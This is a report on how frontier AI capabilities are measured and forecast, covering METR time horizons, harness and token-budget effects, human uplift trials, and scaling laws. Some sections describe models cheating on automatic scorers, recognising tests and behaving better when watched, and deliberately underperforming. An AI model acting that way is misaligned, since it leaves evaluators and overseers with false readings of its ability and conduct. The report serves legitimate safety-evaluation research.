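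The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

Cheating caused a much larger discrepancy. An automatic scorer may accept an answer that exploits a flaw in the test. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which would be about a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. A larger sample of people or tasks would not settle how to count these runs, because that depends on what evaluators want to measure. A run that passes by cheating does not show that the model can do the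 intended work, but it may show a skill at finding loopholes that matters for safety.

A small set of tasks also lets companies raise their scores with little effort. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, many of them about cybersecurity or training models. A developer could train on similar problems, pass one or two more tasks and gain a noticeably longer horizon. The post does not show that anyone did this.

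### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. The new suite's tasks are much longer, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

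The new figure makes it less likely that the fast growth of early 2026 came from a handful of the longest tasks in the old suite. But the human completion times for the longest new tasks are estimates, and an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons double 3.3 times in a year. If tasks at the year-end horizon actually took humans half as long as METR estimated, one of those doublings would come from the estimation error, and the real doubling time would be about five months.

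Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

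One explanation is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that can be checked automatically. These tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so a suite of them may overstate how fast models improve at other work. The judgement tests reduce this bias, but they depend on human graders, who are slower and may disagree. A test that every model fails also cannot distinguish between them. If METR's staff find one useful design among next year's entries, they will know that models have improved but not by how much.

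### The cost of harder tests

Longer tasks need more human work. METR has not published what its timings cost, but we can make a rough estimate from its other figures. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so four people attempting one month-long task would work about 668 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR has assumed in another study, that would cost about $100,000. Thirty such tasks would take about 20,000 hours, eight times the human work in the whole original study, and cost about $3 million.

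The cost could be higher, because people also fail some tasks. In the largest part of the original suite, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. At that rate, METR would need about eight attempts to time four successful ones, which would double the cost to $6 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for a nonprofit.

More money can do little to shorten the delay, because timing a person on a month-long task takes at least a month, and on a six-month task at least six. If horizons double every four months, newer models will have longer horizons by the time the measurements are ready. METR can save time by asking experts to estimate how long tasks take, but those estimates add another source of error.

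Evaluations can instead measure how much a model can improve something, with no fixed passing mark. METR's expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then stop finding more, so they achieve more than humans on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

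METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training another 1% faster. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

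This measure is harder to saturate than a pass mark, and it includes the cost of running both the agent and its experiments. However, the human costs come from an AI model's estimates and interviews with two contributors, and METR calls these figures very uncertain. The measure also covers only one project, which people had already improved 82 times.

### How far to trust the hours

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in human task times affect METR's time horizons. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or an expert's guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because people who give up would probably have needed longer than those who finished.

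The largest change came from assuming that METR's task times have a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. That moved every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so when the estimate is 12 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

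Errors that vary with task length do not cancel out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it would underestimate how long an ordinary professional needs for those tasks, and therefore how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR to provide it.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. On their curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

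This correction mostly affects older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so it leaves the recent trend largely intact. It matters more for future tests. If tasks that take people between one week and one month are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from one week to one month. The model would then reach a one-month threshold much earlier than the past trend suggests. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond the 30-hour tasks used so far.

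Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones: a computer scores every answer, agents don't have to deal with one another, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

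That conclusion goes too far, because models improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", based on 16 features of real work such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, as Witkin would expect. The estimated length of the tasks models can complete is therefore more doubtful than how fast that length is growing, at least for software. Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be only weakly related to its difficulty for models. METR found a low correlation between the two in tasks about understanding videos.

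### Capability without a natural unit

A deeper objection is that capability has no natural unit. A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable, just as a runner who can cover 20 kilometres is not necessarily twice as fit as one who can cover ten. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model uses AI systems' passes and failures, along with how long each task takes humans, to place task difficulty and system ability on a common scale. That scale is arbitrary, because stretching or shifting all the values together leaves every prediction unchanged. METR expresses such a scale in hours to make it easier to understand, and the shape of the graph depends on that choice.

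The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, has recently risen by about 14 points a year, in a roughly straight line. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, so the same progress is roughly linear on the ECI but exponential when measured by time horizon.

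Hours can be a useful unit even if they are not a natural one. If a dangerous project would take a skilled person three months, it helps to know whether models can do projects of that length. But the answer is only as accurate as the hours, which are the least certain part of the measure. METR's published horizons may be better evidence of how models compare with one another. Nguyen and Fithian found that these horizons almost match the unitless abilities in their own statistical model once those abilities are rescaled.

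The choice of scale also limits what we can infer about the future from past data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data about equally well, but their forecasts are very different.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed tasks from its researchers' own work without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These real tasks can be vague or impossible, and they were not selected for automatic scoring.

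Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but 35% of those that involved launching it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate was 25% for code that runs and serves models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a rate of only 29% for creating environments to train and evaluate models. This fits METR's finding that models are still poor at designing evaluations. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences.

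Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale, derived from ECI scores, are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected.

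The gap is real, but part of it may arise because the two scales are based on different people's working times. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to complete tasks on METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect what its own staff would need, dividing by those factors reduces the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges this difference but puts it at no more than tenfold. The comparison also relies on converting ECI scores into hours for models stronger than those METR could measure reliably.

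His claim about slow growth depends on the choice of 80%. A logistic curve drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month shows roughly how much that choice matters, if the middles of the two groups are taken to be about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Horizon in OpenAI's data (rough calculation) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
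| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon hardly grows, because success rates improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% values are less reliable because they extrapolate from a curve fitted to tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Both rows also depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. If they delegated harder work, the success rates understate the improvement.

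The researchers value the agents despite their low reliability. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. An agent that often fails can still be useful if people can easily spot its failures. An attacker, for example, can run each attempted exploit to see whether it works. A threshold for cyberattacks could therefore use a success rate well below 50%, while one for AI systems that work without supervision would need a much higher rate.

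## What a safety test can miss

A model's score depends on the test's conditions as well as the model. Evaluators choose the prompt, the tools and the limit on computation, and someone who chooses differently may get much better performance from the same model. This matters most for low scores, because developers use them to argue that a model is below a capability threshold.

### Why a score is a lower bound

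Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks. The evaluators have shown that it can complete about 30% of such tasks with their set-up. A user can copy that set-up or build a better one, so the best success rate within users' reach is at least about 30%. If p(s) is the success rate with set-up s, then

ability = highest p(s) of any set-up a user could build ≥ p(the evaluators' set-up)

Elicitation, the search for a set-up that brings out more of a model's ability, can raise the lower bound that a test gives for that ability. It cannot establish an upper bound, because someone may still find a set-up that the evaluators did not try.

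Even the lower bound holds only if users can repeat the successes. It fails if the model cheated or had memorised the answers, and it can fail if the test gave the model help that users lack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, measured the effect of one kind of help, which was telling models whether their answers were right. Models could submit many answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge. Those that got feedback after each attempt improved on their first-answer score by 25.2 percentage points, while those without it gained 9.3. A hacker can get such feedback by running an exploit, which either works or fails, but someone who asks about a laboratory procedure may not learn for weeks whether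 the answer was right.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every company's models. In this harness, the model can write notes and carry them from move to move, but it must decide what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear below with the cost of each run.

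| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the lowest setting scored higher than the Standard harness's best result and cost less. So an evaluator using the Standard harness could not have found the higher score by choosing a more expensive run.

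OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the rise to retained reasoning and condensed context. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to use the Standard harness for a ranking, but a safety evaluator wants to know the most a user could achieve. If a rule applied to any model that solved 80% of these games, Astra would be well below the threshold with one harness and well above it with the other.

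### How success grows with the budget

Evaluators usually limit inference compute by capping the number of tokens an agent may read and write during a task. AISI and the security company Irregular raised these caps well above usual levels. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

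AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern in longer simulated attacks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

Token budgets also affect time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Across models from the past year, the horizon also grows about 60% faster at the higher cap. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower cap. Applying the same correction to that estimate, which covers a slightly longer period, would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months.

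AISI kept the low cap for its published trend because, without it, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable but understates what all of them can do.

A fixed token cap limits agents most on the longest tasks. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. The number of tokens needed grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If models' time horizons double every four months, token caps must grow four- to eightfold a year to keep up, unless models learn to use fewer tokens.

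These results come mainly from cybersecurity and programming. McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models in mathematics, medicine and other fields, with larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. The last column below shows the models' average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
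|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain looks small mostly because the budget rose by little more than a third. Its gain per doubling of the budget is close to FrontierMath's, though the FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget cap. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. Extra computation seems to help most where an agent can check its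 own work, such as by running code, so a biology quiz may need a much smaller budget than a hacking test.

Returns can also shrink at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. It compares running one long session with keeping the best of many independent attempts. If one batch has ten times as many attempts as another, the best answer will be in the larger batch ten times out of eleven, which equals a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale used in chess. All four systems kept improving with longer sessions, but by the largest budgets a tenfold increase was worth less than 400 points. At that stage, a user would do better to spend any remaining budget on new attempts, provided they can tell which result is best.

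### Matching a well-funded user

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That budget is 25 times as large, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(tokens / 2 million)

AISI's most expensive runs at 50 million tokens cost just under $60, though the average was about $10. The table extrapolates linearly from the higher price. Its last column shows the cost of a suite of 71 tasks with five runs each, the size of the cyber suite McFadyen and colleagues describe.

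| Tokens per run | Success rate on the line | Cost of one run | Cost of the whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $2.40 | $850 |
| 50 million | 30% | $60 | $21,000 |
| 500 million | 48% | $600 | $210,000 |
| 5 billion | 66% | $6,000 | $2.1 million |

A criminal interested in one target can pay $6,000 once. Evaluators who want to match that spending on every task must pay it 355 times, because they don't know which task the criminal will care about. In general,

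cost of a matching test = number of tasks × runs per task × the user's budget for one target

Evaluators can save money by using large budgets only for tasks the model fails with smaller ones. They can also measure performance at small budgets and extrapolate, but the result then depends on the shape of the curve. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually, and *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that it may do so early. AISI is working on forecasts of this kind and on "minimum informative budgets", at which extra computation no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

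Old tests become less informative as token prices fall. If prices halve every year, $60 buys four times as many tokens after two years. On the line above, that would raise the success rate by about 11 points without any change to the model. A safety result based on what attackers can afford therefore needs an expiry date, especially for a model whose weights are public.

Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the spending cap is too low for anything to succeed, falls as the cap rises, and rises again once most of the money goes to runs that have already failed. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for testing what is economical. But a state or a determined criminal may spend far more, so a test with that budget can't rule out that they could succeed.

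### Two solved problems or five

A test by Epoch AI shows how much of a model's ability evaluators can miss on a fixed budget and how expensive it is to find out. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

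GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. This first run cost about $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

The successful attempts were cheap. Solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, and no solution to any of the five cost more than that. Most of the money went to failed attempts, because nobody knew in advance which problems could be solved. An attacker choosing among many targets faces the same uncertainty, but one who already knows a promising target may pay only for the successful attempt.

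Astra might also be able to solve some of the problems it failed. Epoch AI tested it on most of them between two and five times. Even if each attempt had a 45% chance of success, five independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. Five failures are therefore weak evidence that Astra can't solve a particular problem, though the 172 failures together show that it could not easily solve most of the list.

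Requiring a formal proof may also hide some ability. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI used a newer, unreleased model, so these solutions aren't evidence that Astra could have found them. Still, a 3% score in September was a poor guide to what AI could do with these problems two months later.

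### How much a model helps people

For many dangers, the important question is how much more a person can do with the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express this uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A U of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. They recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people add anything or merely pass on its answers.

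Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on computer-based tasks. With AI models, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, although the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

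The models often did better alone than with a novice, so people can also fail to elicit what a model can do, by asking the wrong question or rejecting a good answer. Like a benchmark, a human trial therefore gives a lower bound on a model's capability, because users with more practice may get more from the same model.

A laboratory study gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless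 virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the difference means little. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial using a one-sided test would need about 440 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

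Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a somewhat lower chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling.

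Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They propose that researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying, such as fivefold uplift, and then test whether the data exclude it. The interval from Hong's trial excludes fivefold uplift for a typical task, so the trial is informative about untrained novices using mid-2025 models. The interval does not exclude a doubling, which could matter if many people attempted an attack.

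Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. In a METR (2026) post, a researcher who helped run the trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The AI group had o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a novice more than a written answer. Models also often got DNA sequences wrong, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. Better-trained users might have done more, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

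The trial was also out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had ended on 22 August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks.

For newer AI systems, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. They would save human trials for spot checks and for cases where the prediction looks worrying. This would be much faster, but the statistical model has to be fitted to past trials, and there are few good ones. It would also have to account for the kind of task. The two studies above used several of the same AI models, with the same benchmark scores, and found about fourfold uplift at a computer but no clear uplift in the laboratory.

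### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many tests are easy to recognise because they have multiple-choice answers, invented companies or unusually tidy problems. If a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, the results may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

Researchers can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, which is simple but misses anything the model does not write down. They can also use a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. They fit the formula to tell tests from ordinary use, using examples of both. A common score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the network contains information about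 the difference. To find out whether this information affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the model acts differently.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A model's parameter count normally stays the same during such a run, so size is unlikely to explain the increase. Evaluators who tested an early version would have underestimated evaluation awareness in the later one.

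Studies disagree on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that awareness followed a power law, which would let researchers forecast it for larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models from three families and did not confirm it. In two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe score either fluctuated or fell as models grew. The same paper found that what probes detect inside a model can differ from what the model does, so even a reliable power law for probe scores would not predict behaviour.

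Size may change how models recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models reacted to the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. They then took 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness, removed the cues, and counteracted the corresponding signals inside the models. Together, these changes altered the models' behaviour in about 71% of cases, more than either did alone. If the pattern holds for stronger models, evaluators will need to make test situations realistic, not just reword the prompts. However, the largest model in these studies had 70 billion parameters, while leading models probably have a trillion or more, so none of the studies is a sound basis for forecasts about frontier models.

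Awareness affects tests of tendencies more directly than tests of ability. Suppose a model misuses passwords in 10% of real situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, evaluators will observe

observed rate = 10% × (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test cases when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of the cases as tests, evaluators observe misbehaviour in 9.8% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, they observe 7.9%, which is still a clear warning. If it recognises 95%, they observe only 0.5% and might conclude that the model is safe. The rate of awareness in the particular test therefore matters more than an average over many tests, especially if a model most easily recognises the tests about serious harm.

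### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model may recognise that it is being tested and still give its best answers, in which case its capability score is as good as any other. A model can also score lower because it openly refuses to answer, which involves no concealment. For example, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one virology benchmark, so part of a low score there could reflect caution.

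| What happens in the test | Effect on the score | What a "below threshold" verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tools or a small budget | Too low, by an amount that better set-ups can reduce | Valid for users with similar means |
| Awareness alone | Little effect on ability scores, but tendencies may look safer | Still usable for ability, doubtful for tendencies |
| Open refusal | Too low, but evaluators can see why | Depends on whether users can overcome the refusal |
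| Deliberate underperformance | Too low by an unknown amount | No evidence that the ability is absent |

When a model holds back, its score is still a lower bound on its ability, because it did at least that well. But the usual arguments for an upper bound fail. The rule that 100 failures put the true success rate below about 3% assumes that the model tried every time. The budget curves are unreliable for the same reason. A model that holds back may gain nothing from ten times the tokens, and evaluators could mistake its flat curve for a real plateau.

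Evaluators can train a copy of the model to solve the tested tasks. If its score jumps after only a few examples, the model probably had the ability already, although the training may have added to it. If the score barely changes, the original low result is more credible, but a strong model might have needed more or different training. A verdict that a model is below a threshold should therefore state the assumed user, that user's budget, and any evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

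## How well AI capabilities have been forecast

Anyone who sets a threshold in advance relies on a forecast of what future models will be able to do. Researchers make these forecasts in three ways. They use scaling laws to predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They extend past trends in measured abilities, such as METR's time horizon. They ask experts or experienced forecasters for their judgement. Scaling laws have the best record, but loss is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

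### Predicting loss

Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI has proposed for industry-wide limits. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss follows a power law, so that each tenfold increase in parameters, data or compute lowers it by about the same percentage. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that became a standard reference:

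loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Epoch AI later reanalysed the same data and got somewhat different constants, so the second decimal place is doubtful.

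Developers have successfully used such formulas to predict the results of large training runs. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In November 2026, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to *AI #196*. If they did, outsiders could check whether the earlier patterns still hold for the largest models.

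The drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1, but neither measure shows whether the larger model can find flaws in a bank's software. Loss is an average over billions of words, and a dangerous skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one word in 100,000 depends on knowing how to handle a virus in a laboratory. If the model's loss on those words fell from 5 to 1, its overall loss would fall by only 0.00004. Averaging makes loss regular, but it also hides the changes that safety evaluators care about. Scaling laws of this kind also leave out gains from post-training and inference compute.

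### How smooth progress becomes a jump

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the next larger ones did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

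A jump like this can come from steady improvement if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step task with probability p^50.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps out of 50 | Chance that all 50 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 49 | 36.4% |
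| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95.1% |

When per-step accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps increases by a tenth, but the chance of finishing the task increases more than a hundredfold. A benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks would therefore show almost no progress at first and then a sudden jump.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that most claims of emergence arise in this way. It found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the same models improved smoothly. They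 also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This is a strong argument about measurement, but the jumps can still cause harm. An attacker needs working malware, and getting 45 of 50 steps right may be useless. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for that attacker, whose chance of success really does rise from 0.5% to 60%. The argument is more useful to forecasters, who should measure partial success in weak models and use it to calculate when complete success will become likely. However, a small error in per-step accuracy can greatly change the result. An evaluator who estimates it at 98% when it is really 99% will predict a success rate of 36% instead of 60%. The formula also ignores agents' ability to notice and correct their own mistakes.

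The choice of score does not explain every sudden improvement. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when they used scores that gave partial credit. Forecasters have little to extrapolate from in such cases, because weaker models show few signs of the skill.

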